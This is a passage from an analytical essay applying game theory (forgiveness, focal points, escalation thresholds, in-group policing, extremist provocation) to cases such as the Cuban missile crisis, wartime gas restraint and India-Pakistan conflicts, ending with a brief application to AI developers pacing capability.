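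Kennedy was in effect waiting for a second breach, but he had little reason to think the first was an error. One adviser argued that an undisciplined Cuban gun crew might fire by accident but a missile site with a Russian crew would not. American intelligence had detected the radar signals of a site preparing to fire, but could not tell from them who had given the order.

Two Soviet generals had decided to shoot down the plane without authority from Moscow. In an account published by the National Security Archive (2008), one of them, General Leonid Garbuz, recalled fearing that the plane had photographed Soviet missile positions, including those of nuclear cruise missiles about 15 miles from the American naval base at Guantánamo. The Soviet commander in Cuba, General Issa Pliyev, had repeatedly asked the defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, for permission to shoot down spy planes but received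 no answer. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Pliyev had kidney disease and had gone to rest after a sleepless night, while commanders of the missile units were demanding to fire. Garbuz and General Stepan Grechko could reach neither Pliyev nor Moscow in time, and Grechko proposed that they take responsibility themselves.

Malinovsky (1962), in *Note, R. Malinovsky to Comrade N.S. Khruschev*, reported the next day that Soviet forces had destroyed the plane to stop the United States from getting the photographs. The generals therefore acted deliberately, but for the Soviet government the attack was an error of execution. An American air strike would have punished that government for a decision it had not made, and Soviet officers with nuclear weapons nearby would have had to decide how to respond.

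Moscow was partly to blame because it had not answered Pliyev's requests. Garbuz's account is also a participant's recollection of the decision. Still, it shows that the actions of a disciplined crew are poor evidence of a leader's intentions.

Kennedy's own side made such a mistake that day, when a second U-2 strayed over the Soviet Union after a navigational error before returning safely. The National Security Archive quotes Kennedy's complaint that there is "always some SOB who doesn't get the word".

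### When forgiveness stops paying

The value of forgiveness depends on how many breaches are deliberate. In the earlier example with a discount factor of 0.9, a tit-for-tat player gained 3.7 by letting a single attack pass. Suppose the attacker instead means to attack in every round. Letting one attack pass before retaliating lowers the victim's payoff by 1, while letting every attack pass lowers it by 10. Forgiving once is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the attack was deliberate is below 79 per cent, but always forgiving is worthwhile only if that chance is below 27 per cent.

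These limits assume that the victim's policy doesn't change how others behave. If opponents learn that a first attack goes unpunished, more of them will attack on purpose, and forgiveness may no longer be the better choice, even though it was when most breaches were accidental.

The experiment at Harvard included an environment of this kind, where the ratio of benefit to cost was lowest and always attacking was the only equilibrium. In that environment, 43 per cent of participants either always attacked or attacked first and then played tit-for-tat. Always attacking earned more than twice as much as tit-for-two-tats.

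A second attack can be much more informative than the first. Suppose 1 per cent of opponents attack in every round, and the rest attack only by mistake, in 1 per cent of rounds. After one attack, the opponent is about as likely to be hostile as not. After two in a row, the chance that the opponent is hostile is 99 per cent. Waiting for a second attack helps less against someone who attacks only occasionally and passes it off as an accident. Some participants at Harvard said they had tried something similar, cooperating at first and then attacking in the hope that their partners would blame errors.

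Waiting is also dangerous if the first attack could destroy the victim's ability to respond. If the victim can safely wait, the offender can help by making amends that a deliberate attacker would find too burdensome, such as paying for the damage or letting the victim inspect the forces involved. An apology alone helps less because a deliberate attacker could easily make one too.

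## Recognisable limits that rivals keep without agreement

Rivals who want to keep a conflict small have to observe the same limit, but they often cannot negotiate one. The folk theorem does not single out one pattern of restraint for them to follow. Schelling's solution was the focal point, an outcome that players settle on because each expects the others to see it as the obvious one.

### Coordination without talking

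Schelling gave puzzles to what he called an unscientific sample of respondents, who had to match each other's answers without communicating. When he asked them to name heads or tails, 36 chose heads and 6 chose tails. When he asked where and when they would meet someone in New York City with nothing arranged, more than half chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. The respondents came from New Haven, Connecticut, which may explain why so many chose the railway station.

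A good clue has to be unique as well as prominent. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the 11 people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose a crossroads each picked a different one.

People could also coordinate when their interests conflicted. In one problem, two commanders each want as much land as possible without a clash, and they must order their troops to a line without consulting each other. Twenty-eight participants drew the line exactly along a river, while the other 15 drew 14 different lines. A commander who thought the river unfair had no other line that the opponent was likely to choose.

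Focal points depend on how the players see the problem. In one of Schelling's problems, two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to divide a tax of $25, and most respondents chose $10 and $15, in proportion to income. When Schelling added details about family size and spending habits, most split the tax equally. A negotiator who can decide which facts are discussed therefore has some influence over which outcome looks obvious.

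### Stopping places in a war

Schelling thought that enemies in a limited war each want an advantage, but both would lose from a wider war. He concluded that they need a limit that differs in kind from the alternatives, because an opponent cannot tell where a change of degree will end. An opponent can expect troops who retreat to a river to make a stand there, but troops who retreat a mile beyond it may look as if they will keep going.

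Several such lines in the Korean War were geographic. The sea surrounded most of the battlefield, a river marked the northern border, and the 38th parallel had divided the two Korean states. In Indochina, the United States gave French forces equipment but not troops. It could show that it had sent no ground forces, but if it had sent a few, it would have had trouble showing that it would not send more.

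A country that wants to keep a conflict limited after a local attack has reason to retaliate in the same place, because it then stays within a boundary the attacker has already set. If it retaliates elsewhere, the attacker has to guess the new boundary before deciding how to reply.

One side can propose a limit without the other's consent. In another of Schelling's puzzles, one player proposed a letter just before the organiser cut off communication. Nearly all the partners then chose that letter, since no other had been mentioned. Governments may still refuse to discuss limits in advance, because an enemy that expects a war to stay limited has less to fear from starting one.

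### What a focal point can and cannot do

Suppose A and B are at war and both have a new weapon. They could not use it at all, or use it only against troops at the front, which would favour A because its army is better protected. A side that breaks the limit gets 5 in that round. After that, both use the weapon freely and get 1 a round. As with Grim, a side keeps a limit worth v per round if its discount factor is at least (5 − v)/(5 − 1).

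| Limit | A's payoff per round | B's payoff per round | A keeps it if d is at least | B keeps it if d is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No use | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Front line only | 4 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, both limits are equilibria. Complete non-use is worth 30 to each side, and the front-line limit is worth 40 to A and 20 to B. Suppose that if the two sides start with different limits, each treats the other as an offender and they move at once to unlimited use, which is worth 10 to each. A should then choose non-use only if it thinks B is at least 60 per cent likely to choose it too. For B, the threshold is 33 per cent.

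If each rival thinks the other is equally likely to choose either limit, A chooses the front line and B chooses non-use, so they end up with no limit. A focal point prevents this by making both confident that the other will choose non-use.

With a discount factor of 0.6, B would break the front-line limit, so only non-use can last. With a discount factor of 0.4, both sides would break non-use and B would also break the front-line limit, so neither limit can last, however obvious it is. A focal point helps players choose among patterns that are already equilibria, but it cannot restrain a player who gains more by attacking.

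In the Korean War, the 38th parallel was a conspicuous line, and China clearly warned that it would intervene. The United Nations forces crossed the parallel anyway because their commanders thought China was unlikely to do so.

### Poison gas and nuclear weapons

The armies of the Second World War had large stocks of poison gas but generally did not use it against each other. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned its use in war, so the restraint was not wholly tacit. Schelling argued that "no gas" was almost the only rule enemies could settle on without detailed negotiation. Other possible rules would have allowed gas only against soldiers, only in defence, or only after a warning. Some might have been fairer, but each would have raised questions about how much gas was allowed, and where. A "no gas" rule is also easier to monitor, because any confirmed gas attack breaks it, whereas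 under a rule that permits some gas the victim must judge whether an attack was allowed.

Fear of reprisal is a rival explanation. Churchill warned in 1942 that Britain would retaliate if Germany used gas against the Soviet Union, and Roosevelt made a similar threat on behalf of the Allies in 1943. Italy had used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Japan used it in China, both against opponents who could not reply in kind.

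Gas may also have had little military value. Soldiers had masks, the wind could change, and contaminated ground would have slowed an attacker's own advance. Some leaders still thought it might be worth using. In 1944 Churchill asked his military chiefs to study gas attacks on Germany, and they advised against them.

Moral revulsion probably influenced some governments, but it can't explain why Germany didn't use gas on the battlefield, since the Nazi government was murdering enormous numbers of people with gas in its death camps.

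The same explanations apply differently to nuclear weapons, which no state has used in war since 1945. Schelling thought a ban on all of them was easier to keep than a limit on their size or targets. Fear of reprisal explains much of the restraint between the United States and the Soviet Union. It explains less of the restraint before 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, or in wars against countries without them, although some of those had nuclear-armed allies. During the Korean War, American planners also doubted that there were many suitable targets.

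The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that a moral taboo also restrained American leaders. The public may not fully share this taboo. In a survey experiment that Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published in 2017, a majority of American respondents approved of a hypothetical nuclear strike on Iranian civilians to save American soldiers' lives.

These explanations are compatible with Schelling's. Reprisal, uselessness and revulsion might make restraint worthwhile, while the focal point helps explain why the limit was zero. The cases of Italy and Japan fit the example above, because the same conspicuous rule did not protect victims who could not punish a breach. Even "none" needs a definition. The United States used tear gas in Vietnam and maintained that the Geneva Protocol did not cover it.

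### When the obvious line favours one side

Later experiments confirm that people can use a clue to coordinate when they have no reason to prefer one outcome to another. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden's *The Nature of Salience* (1994) compared people who picked any answer they liked with people who were rewarded for matching a partner. The rewarded group matched much more often, which suggests they were looking for an answer others would recognise rather than just naming their own favourite.

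Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) found in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* that players often coordinated on a prominent label when their payoffs were equal, but often failed to when their payoffs differed even slightly. In one version, participants imagined that they and a University of Chicago student each had to choose between Chicago skyscrapers. The pattern of failures suggested that players reasoned only a few steps about each other, without reaching an equilibrium.

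Schelling's own figures are consistent with this. If the people in his heads-or-tails question were paired at random, about three-quarters of the pairs would match. In another version, matching on heads paid one player $3 and the other $2, and matching on tails reversed the amounts. There, 16 of 22 players in one role and 15 of 22 in the other chose heads, so only 58 per cent of random pairs would match, compared with 50 per cent if the players had tossed coins.

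When the stakes are higher, both players have more to lose if they fail to coordinate. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that raising the stakes increased coordination on the prominent label when payoffs were symmetric, but made no difference when they were asymmetric.

Rivals of unequal strength seldom benefit equally from a limit. A ban on a weapon is a bigger loss for the side that has more of it, and a border at a river may leave one side with the better land. The disadvantaged side has a reason to try a different limit, and its opponent may expect this. But the experiments probably exaggerate the danger for rivals who can watch each other over time, since their players chose only once and could not talk. Crawford and colleagues note that Schelling also considered focal points based on precedent and communication, which their own labels left out. Unequal rivals can use these to support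 a limit, provided it still leaves the disadvantaged side better off than fighting without one.

### The "armed attack" threshold

One limit in international law depends on how grave a use of force is. Article 51 of the United Nations Charter preserves a state's right to defend itself if an "armed attack" occurs. In the Nicaragua case of 1986, the International Court of Justice reserved that term for the gravest uses of force. A commission on the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia later found that border clashes between small infantry units do not qualify, even if people die.

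Cohen and Bitton (2015), in *The Threshold Requirement in Asymmetric Conflicts*, asked why strong states accept this rule. A strong state could threaten full-scale war after any attack by a weaker state's proxies, which would give the weaker state a strong reason to restrain them. Cohen and Bitton think this threat usually fails because both states would rather renegotiate than fight the war. Farrell and Maskin raised the same objection to mutually harmful punishments.

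In a numerical example, the strong state suffers damage of 20 in every period and threatens war if attacks exceed that level. A war would mean a loss of 300, and losses that continue forever count as ten times the loss in one period. If war ends the attacks, starting one unprovoked means losing 300 to avoid losing 200, so the strong state tolerates the usual attacks. If it ignores a larger attack, the weak state is emboldened and raises the damage to 30 a period, or 300 in total. Adding the damage from the latest attack makes war the smaller loss, so the threat at first appears credible.

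The weak state can then offer to return to the old level. The table compares this with a second case, in which the usual damage is 100 per period, war reduces it to 70, and ignoring a provocation raises it to 120.

| Strong state's response to a larger attack | Total cost if usual damage is 20 | Total cost if usual damage is 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Go to war | 300 | 1,000 |
| Ignore it and suffer more attacks | 300 plus the latest attack | 1,200 plus the latest attack |
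| Agree to return to the old level | 200 plus the latest attack | 1,000 plus the latest attack |

In the first case, the strong state accepts the offer as long as the latest attack did less than 100 in damage. The weak state foresees this, so the threat does not deter it. In the second case, the strong state prefers war to returning to the old level, so the threat remains credible even if the states can renegotiate.

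If the strong state would lose 300 in a war that ended the attacks for good, fighting becomes worthwhile for it once the attacks do 30 in damage per period. The weak state gains from doing damage but would suffer far more than the strong one in a war, so it does best by keeping the damage just below that level. The same incentive exists under any limit of degree, including a proposed ceiling on AI capability, if one side gains from getting as close to the limit as possible.

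A victim can weaken the incentive to keep attacks below the threshold for war by counting small attacks together. Israel did this when it cited years of rocket fire to justify attacking Lebanon in 2006 and Gaza in 2008, and Cohen and Bitton report growing legal acceptance of this approach. A victim can also respond to lesser attacks with limited force, so that the attacker still faces consequences.

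The model implies that the weak state can provoke more safely if outsiders reliably talk both sides back from war. Cohen and Bitton contrast the diplomacy that eased the crisis between India and Pakistan after an attack on India's parliament in 2001 with Turkey's threat of war against Syria in 1998. Few outside powers had reason to stop Turkey, and Syria ended its support for the Kurdish militant group PKK. These cases illustrate the theory but do not test it, and the comparison leaves out the risk of nuclear war between India and Pakistan.

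The model also assumes that the weak state knows where the line is, controls the attackers and wants to avoid war. Hassan Nasrallah, who led the Lebanese group Hezbollah, said after the 2006 war that he would not have ordered the raid that started it if he had foreseen Israel's response. A provoker that wants retaliation, as Menon thought the Pakistan Army did in 2008, would have no reason to stop short of the line.

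### Does escalation run out of control?

Some theorists doubt that rivals can stop at any line once fighting has begun. In the spiral model, which the political scientist Robert Jervis examined in 1976, each side's response provokes the other until neither controls the result. An essay in Military Strategy Magazine objects that Schelling treated war as a series of rational decisions and gave too little weight to passion and chance. It adds that an opponent may be willing to accept any loss to get what it wants.

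Kilgour and Zagare (2007), in *Explaining Limited Conflicts*, model escalation as a choice. A challenger decides whether to start a conflict. The defender can concede, respond in kind or escalate by crossing a line that both recognise. If the defender responds in kind, the challenger can stop or escalate, and if the challenger escalates, the defender can escalate too. Both prefer peace to a limited conflict and a limited conflict to an all-out one.

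Limited conflict occurs in this game only if the challenger is unsure whether the defender will fight. If the players know each other's preferences, the challenger is either deterred or attacks a defender it knows will concede.

In Kilgour and Zagare's numerical example, the challenger gets 60 from peace, 100 if the defender concedes and 40 from a limited conflict. If it expects the defender either to concede or to respond in kind, it does better by starting a conflict when the chance of a concession is above one in three. If the defender unexpectedly responds in kind, the challenger can stop and get 40. A challenger willing to fight an all-out war would get 45 by escalating if the defender then gave way, and 25 if the defender escalated too. It should stop if it thinks the defender is at least 25 per cent likely to escalate.

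The defender's response limits the conflict when it convinces the challenger that the defender would also fight at a higher level. A challenger that expects the defender to fight only at the lower level has a reason to escalate. The defender must also believe the challenger is likely enough to match an escalation, because otherwise the defender might escalate first.

Kilgour and Zagare apply this reasoning to the 1898 crisis at Fashoda, on the upper Nile, where France backed down after unexpected British resistance. They also cite the Korean War, in which the United Nations command reconsidered its aims after China entered. They think surprise made one side more cautious in both cases. On this view, a defender whose only response is all-out cannot fight a limited conflict, because it must either concede or escalate.

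The model does not show that limited conflict is likely. The numerical example has between two and six equilibria for any set of beliefs, and every equilibrium that permits a limited conflict exists alongside another that rules it out. The historical cases also involve only rivals who did stop, so they cannot show how often others fail to.

Much of the disagreement with the spiral model is about who controls each side's moves. Kilgour and Zagare assume that both sides know whether someone has crossed the line and that each government chooses its own moves. They cite the caution of American and Soviet leaders in the Cold War as evidence against an automatic slide into war. But their game model leaves out unauthorised attacks, such as the shooting down of the U-2 over Cuba.

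## Leaving punishment to the offender's own side

An injured player can also hold back because it expects the offender's own side to punish the offence. This arrangement, called in-group policing, suits conflicts between groups, where a victim may be unable to tell members of the other side apart. Fearon and Laitin (1996), in *Explaining Interethnic Cooperation*, used it to help explain why neighbouring ethnic groups are usually at peace.

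### Strangers who cannot tell each other apart

The model has two groups of equal size. In each round, every person is randomly paired with someone from either group, and each pair plays a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player gets 1 if both hold back and 0 if both attack. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 1.1 and the victim loses 2. The discount factor is 0.95.

Members of a group know one another and remember what each has done. When they meet an outsider, they can tell only which group the person belongs to. So a shopkeeper cheated by a customer from the other group wouldn't recognise that customer next time and couldn't refuse to serve them.

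In the spiral equilibrium, each group responds to a breach by one outsider as if all the outsiders were responsible. A single breach ends cooperation between the groups, while people go on cooperating within their own group. Attacking is then the best reply to any outsider, since holding back would lose 2. The prospect of this feud keeps the peace if people meet outsiders often enough. An attacker gains 0.1 at once and loses 1 in every later meeting with an outsider. If p is the share of meetings that are with outsiders and the feud is permanent, restraint requires

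0.1 ≤ p × 0.95/(1 − 0.95).

So p must be at least 0.0053, or about one meeting in 190. Groups that meet less often have too little to lose from a feud.

Under in-group policing, the victim's group ignores the breach and keeps cooperating with outsiders, while the offender's own group punishes the offender. In a simple version, the offender must hold back in the next round while a partner from the same group attacks. If 5 per cent of meetings are with outsiders, the offender has a 95 per cent chance of meeting someone from the same group and losing 2 instead of getting 1. With a discount factor of 0.95 per round, the expected loss is 0.95 × 0.95 × 3, or about 2.7, far more than the 0.1 gained from the breach.

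An offender who resisted would save 2 but face another round of punishment, so submitting is better. The punishing partner gets 1.1 instead of 1, so it has no reason to agree to skip the punishment, which makes it renegotiation-proof.

Non-retaliation is credible here because it is in each victim's interest. The next outsider the victim meets will almost certainly be someone other than the offender, and will intend not to attack. Attacking that person would gain the victim 0.1 but bring the same punishment from the victim's own group, a loss of 2.7.

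In-group policing requires enough contact within each group, because otherwise offenders would seldom meet anyone who could punish them. With these numbers and a one-round punishment, at least 70 per cent of meetings must be within the group. There is no minimum rate of contact between the groups. The offender's group must also find out who was responsible, which it can usually do more easily than the victim can.

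### What accidents cost

How the two equilibria compare depends heavily on mistakes. Suppose there are 100 cross-group pairs in each round, 5 per cent of meetings are with outsiders, and people in those meetings attack by mistake in one move out of 1,000.

| | Spiral | In-group policing |
|---|---|---|
| Who responds to a breach | Everyone in both groups | The offender's group |
| Minimum contact between groups, without errors | About 0.5 per cent | None |
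| Expected payoff per round, errors of 1 in 1,000 | 0.976 | 0.9997 |
| Expected payoff per round, errors of 1 in 100 | Not an equilibrium | About 0.997 |

The difference arises because a mistake affects everyone under the spiral but only a few people under in-group policing. With 200 people in cross-group pairs, somebody attacks by mistake in 18 per cent of rounds. A feud has to last about six rounds to deter deliberate attacks, so the groups lose nearly half the value of cooperating with each other. The average falls by only 2.4 per cent because so few meetings are with outsiders.

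At an error rate of 1 in 100, somebody attacks by mistake in 87 per cent of rounds. A feud is then almost certain to begin whatever any one person does, so a deliberate attacker loses very little by attacking, and even the threat of a permanent feud is no longer enough to deter attacks. Errors also raise the minimum contact that the spiral needs, from 0.5 per cent of meetings to about 2.9 per cent at the lower error rate.

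### Will a group punish its own members?

The obvious objection is that a group may protect its own members. In the model, punishing an offender is profitable, but in practice it may mean imprisoning a relative or someone the neighbours regard as a hero. If the other group has promised to ignore every breach, the offender's own side loses nothing by protecting the offender.

The usual reply is that the offender's group can punish the offender visibly, and the injured group can threaten to return to feuding if it sees no punishment. With 100 cross-group pairs in each round, cooperation with outsiders is worth 100 a round to each group, or 1,900 over all later rounds. If the offender's group expects to lose this by not punishing, it will punish the offender unless protecting the offender is worth more.

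The injured side's restraint therefore depends on a conditional threat. It retaliates unless the other side punishes the offender. This is more demanding than the unconditional restraint of Maynard Smith and Price's "Mouse". It is also sensitive to error, though less so than the spiral, because the injured side may miss a punishment that took place. If it misses one in 100, accidents will start a feud about once in 550 rounds, compared with about once every six rounds of peace under the spiral.

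Visible punishment is harder to arrange in practice than in the model. If outsiders can't recognise individuals, the group can punish a scapegoat and let the real offender go. A public trial or an outside observer would make such a substitution more difficult. The threat also does little good if the group is willing but too weak to punish the offender.

Fearon and Laitin give examples that suggest both equilibria occur in practice. The Ottoman Empire, for instance, left much of the discipline of its Christian and Jewish communities to their own leaders and courts. Such cases show that in-group policing is possible, but not how often groups manage it.

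Wilson (2015) extended the model from two equal groups to any number of groups of any size. Size matters because the same number of meetings between groups is a larger share of all meetings for a smaller group. If 100 pairs from different groups meet in each round, these are 20 per cent of meetings for a group of 500 but only 1 per cent for a group of 10,000. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the larger group has too little contact with the smaller one to sustain the spiral. Its members would gain by attacking outsiders, even though the minority had good reason to keep the peace.

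Wilson also allowed for people having several overlapping identities, such as religion and language, and being uncertain which one will matter in a given situation. In-group policing is harder to apply in such a society. Two people may be on the same side in a quarrel about language but on opposite sides in one about religion, so it may be unclear who should punish an offender.

### Extremists who want a fight

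In-group policing deters people who gain from the breach itself, but an extremist may care more about what the two sides do afterwards. *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2012) examines how such a person can push two leaders into a conflict that neither wants. Kellogg Insight's *A Strategy for Peace* traces their interest in the question to discussions about the September 11 attacks and the Iraq war.

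In the model, leaders A and B choose at the same time whether to attack or hold back. Neither knows how costly the other finds it to attack. An extremist in A's country knows A's cost and can send a public message before the leaders choose. The extremist wants A to attack and B to hold back, and both leaders know this.

Suppose each leader's cost of attacking is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 12. Attacking a leader who holds back brings a benefit of 2, and holding back against an attacker brings a loss of 6. A leader with a cost below 2 always attacks, and one with a cost above 6 never does. Those in between are moderates who want to match the other leader's choice, as in a stag hunt. Without an extremist, each leader attacks if their cost is below 3, which has a 25 per cent chance.

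In the equilibrium where the extremist's message matters, the extremist provokes B only when A's cost is between about 3 and 4. With a cost in that range, A would normally hold back but will attack if sufficiently afraid of B. B understands that a provocation means A is about to attack, so B attacks too unless its own cost is above 6. B's chance of attacking is now 50 per cent, which is enough to make A attack, as B expected.

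When the extremist is present, the chance that both leaders hold back falls from 56 to 49 per cent, and the chance that both attack rises from 6 to 11 per cent. Some of the damage occurs even when the extremist stays silent. B then infers that A is not one of the moderates whom a provocation would have pushed into attacking, so A is more likely to be a leader who attacks anyway. Every type of A and B would be better off without the extremist, including the hawks who share the extremist's views.

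### Why the victims cannot simply ignore it

The historian David Fromkin argued in 1975 that terrorism succeeds only if its targets respond as the terrorists want, so the targets can always defeat it by refusing to respond that way. But in Baliga and Sjöström's equilibrium, a leader who holds back alone is worse off. If B has a cost of 4 and A attacks, B loses 6 by holding back and 4 by attacking.

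The two leaders could do better if both ignored the provocation. If B attacked only when its cost was below 2, the chance of B attacking would be 17 per cent, and a moderate A would hold back. But A may suspect that B is a hawk proposing peace as a trick. Every leader wants the other to hold back, whatever they plan to do themselves, so neither leader can infer the other's intentions from an appeal for calm.

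Domestic politics can remove the peaceful alternative. Suppose B gains popularity worth 5 by responding aggressively to a provocation. B will then attack whenever its cost is below 7, even if A is certain to hold back. B's chance of attacking is therefore at least 58 per cent, which gives moderates in A's position good reason to attack too. Baliga and Sjöström prove that no agreement to be more peaceful can hold once the popularity gain is large enough. They mention Jimmy Carter, who lost the 1980 election partly because he failed to deal effectively with the Iranian hostage crisis.

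Provocation works in this model because each leader becomes more aggressive when the other does. If the game is more like chicken, a moderate backs down when the opponent becomes more aggressive. A hawkish extremist then gains nothing by provoking B, because A would give way. Only a dovish extremist can influence the outcome, for example by holding a peace rally that makes B more aggressive and frightens A into holding back.

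It isn't always clear which game real opponents are playing. Baliga and Sjöström cite Jaeger and Paserman, who found that Palestinian violence increased Israeli violence, while Israeli violence had no effect on Palestinian violence or possibly deterred it. The two sides may therefore respond to aggression in opposite ways.

A provocation can also backfire if the extremist misjudges the leader at home. B may turn hostile while A continues to hold back, which is the worst result for the extremist. This risk is greatest when tensions are low. An uninformed extremist has less to lose when both leaders are already likely to fight.

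The model leaves out the main argument for retaliation, that it may deter the next attack. The leaders choose only once, and the provocation is a message, so the damage it does has no effect on their decisions. The model explains why a single provocation is hard to ignore, but it can't show whether a victim should build a reputation for ignoring provocations.

### Attacks meant to wreck a peace

The political scientists Andrew Kydd and Barbara Walter argue in *Sabotaging the Peace* (2002) that extremists who attack to derail a peace process exploit the uncertainty between moderates on the two sides. The victim doesn't know whether the moderates it is negotiating with are trying to stop the extremists. An attack is more likely to end the negotiations when the victim thinks those moderates are strong, because strong moderates could have prevented it.

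Suppose a government thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the moderates it is negotiating with are trustworthy. If the moderates are strong, an attack gets through 10 per cent of the time when they are trustworthy and 60 per cent of the time when they are not, so an attack lowers the government's trust to 28 per cent. If they are weak, an attack gets through 50 per cent of the time when they are trustworthy and 60 per cent when they are not, and trust falls only to 66 per cent. With the stag hunt payoffs used earlier, cooperation is worthwhile when trust is above one in three. An attack therefore ends the peace process if the moderates are strong but not if they are weak.

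The Israeli-Palestinian peace process of the 1990s broadly fits this account. Hamas, a Palestinian Islamist group that opposed the process, carried out few bombings in 1995, when many Israelis thought the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat was too weak to prevent them. Arafat won an election decisively in January 1996. Hamas bombings in February and March killed dozens of people, and in May Israeli voters narrowly elected Benjamin Netanyahu, a critic of the process. But Israel had assassinated Hamas's chief bomb-maker two weeks before Arafat's election, so revenge could also explain the bombings.

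Giving the moderates more power improves their chances of stopping extremists, but it can also make any attack they fail to stop look more like betrayal.

### When holding back defeats the attacker

Whether restraint works depends on what the attacker wants. Kydd and Walter, in *The Strategies of Terrorism* (2006), distinguish five strategies. They use "provocation" narrowly, for attacks meant to draw indiscriminate violence from the enemy and so drive people to support the terrorists. They call attacks on a peace process "spoiling".

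| Strategy | What the attacker hopes for | Does military restraint defeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Provocation | The victim hurts bystanders, who turn to the attacker | Yes, and carefully aimed force may too |
| Spoiling | The victim stops trusting the moderates | Only if the victim also continues to negotiate |
| Attrition | The victim abandons a policy to avoid further harm | No, because the attacker can continue to inflict harm |
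| Intimidation | People obey because the government looks unable to protect them | No, if restraint makes the government look powerless |
| Outbidding | The attacker's public prefers it to rival groups | Not reliably, because the attack has already shown resolve |

Attackers can combine these strategies. Kydd and Walter think al-Qaida wanted the September 11 attacks both to make support for Israel and Arab governments more damaging to the United States and to provoke a military response that would mobilise Muslims around the world. Military restraint would have denied al-Qaida that response without reducing the damage it had done. A victim that can't tell which aim matters most may do better with arrests and narrowly targeted force than with a large attack or no response.

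### India and Pakistan since 2001

India has tried both mobilisation and restraint. After the September 11 attacks, Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, sent troops to the Afghan border and tried to suppress militant groups at home. In December 2001, militants attacked India's parliament, and India mobilised for war. Musharraf then moved troops from the Afghan border to the Indian one, which took pressure off extremists. Baliga and Sjöström argue that militants sponsored by the ISI, Pakistan's intelligence service, seem to inflame the conflict deliberately, partly for this reason.

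India did not mobilise in the same way after the Mumbai attack of 2008. Pakistan moved some troops towards India that December, but in 2009 its army launched major offensives against militants in Swat and South Waziristan. Menon thought the Pakistan Army wanted a war scare. If the organisers of the attack wanted one too, India's restraint denied them most of it. However, the army had its own reasons to fight the militants in Swat and South Waziristan, who were attacking the Pakistani state.

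The Mumbai attack was a more successful attempt to wreck the peace. India suspended its formal peace talks with Pakistan, and the two governments did not agree to resume them until 2011. Kydd and Walter's theory seems to predict the opposite, because Pakistan's civilian government was too weak to control the militants. The theory fits better if India was judging the army, which India believed could have stopped them. But the theory is hard to disprove if an analyst can choose after the event which Pakistanis India was judging.

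India also expected Pakistan to punish the organisers of the 2008 Mumbai attacks. In January 2009 it gave Pakistan a dossier of evidence against them. Indian police had captured one gunman alive, and in February Pakistan acknowledged that part of the attack had been planned on its territory, so identifying suspects was not the main obstacle. But India believed that Pakistan's intelligence agency, the ISI, was complicit, so in its view it was relying on a state to punish people whom part of that state had supported. Pakistan tried seven suspects behind closed doors. By September 2016 the court had convicted none of them, and the most senior had left prison on bail.

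India also lacked a convincing threat to return to feuding. Menon's reasons for not striking, such as the risk of rallying Pakistanis behind their army, would still apply if Pakistan failed to act. Pakistan could therefore protect the organisers at little military risk, although India did persuade other governments to put pressure on it. In-group policing is supposed to prevent this situation, in which one side holds back and the other does not effectively punish its own offenders.

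Later Indian governments used force, and each operation went further than the last.

| Year | Attack that India blamed on Pakistan-based militants | India's response | What Pakistan did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 19 soldiers killed at an army base in Uri | Ground raids across the Line of Control | Denied that the raids had happened |
| 2019 | 40 paramilitary police killed at Pulwama | Air strike near Balakot, inside Pakistan | Launched air strikes, shot down an Indian jet, then returned its pilot |
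| 2025 | 26 people killed near Pahalgam | Missile and air strikes on nine sites | Fought for four days until a ceasefire |

In 2016, Pakistan denied that India had carried out strikes, which spared its leaders public pressure to retaliate. India's strikes in 2019 and 2025 were too visible to deny, and Pakistan retaliated both times. This fits Baliga and Sjöström's account, in which each side becomes more aggressive when the other does, although both governments stopped well short of full-scale war.

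The record doesn't show that retaliation deterred attacks. The Pulwama bombing came less than two and a half years after the 2016 raids. About six years passed between the Balakot strike and the Pahalgam attack, but Pakistan was also under financial pressure during that time. From 2018 to 2022 the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that combats money laundering and terrorist financing, kept Pakistan on a list of countries under increased monitoring. In 2020 a Pakistani court sentenced Hafiz Saeed, the founder of Lashkar-e-Taiba, for financing terrorism. The offender's own side had visibly punished him, though for an offence other than the Mumbai attack, and probably largely because of the outside financial pressure.

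Indian elections give mixed evidence on whether restraint makes a leader look weak. Prime Minister Manmohan Singh's coalition won re-election in 2009, six months after the Mumbai attack. Narendra Modi won a larger majority in 2019, three months after ordering the Balakot strike. Many other issues influenced both results, but the 2009 result suggests that voters don't always punish restraint.

After the fighting in 2025, Modi said India would respond to any further terrorist attack and would not distinguish between the militants and a government that sponsored them. This threat gives Pakistan a reason to prevent attacks. But if India retaliates after every attack, Pakistan gains nothing militarily by punishing the organisers afterwards, and militants who want a war have an easy way to start one.

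India could instead make retaliation depend on whether Pakistan punished the organisers by a deadline. By Myerson's reasoning, Pakistan would have more reason to punish them if doing so made an Indian strike much less likely. The organisers could no longer count on an attack to start a war. India would need a way to tell real punishment from arrests for show, and its leaders would have to withstand public anger until the deadline. The arrangement would still fail if Pakistan's government wanted to punish the organisers but its army would not allow it.

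## Competing AI developers as players in the game

The players are AI developers, which may be companies or states, and the restraint is pacing, which means deliberately slowing the development of the most capable AI systems. When one developer breaks a limit that its rivals are observing, the rivals usually abandon the limit too. They seldom respond with force, unlike India, which has done so since 2016.

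### Retaliation that recovers lost ground

The provocation is usually a rival's decision to train or release a system that exceeds a limit other developers are observing. Suppose three companies delay training a larger model until they know how to test it for dangerous behaviour, and a fourth company trains one anyway. The fourth company's decision is a provocation, but it is a breach only if that company had also been holding back.

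If the three companies retaliate, they will most likely do it by dropping their own restraint and training larger models too. This harms the fourth company by removing its lead, and it wins back customers and influence they were losing. By contrast, a reprisal such as a trade sanction or a cyberattack does the retaliator some harm and recovers little or nothing of what it lost.

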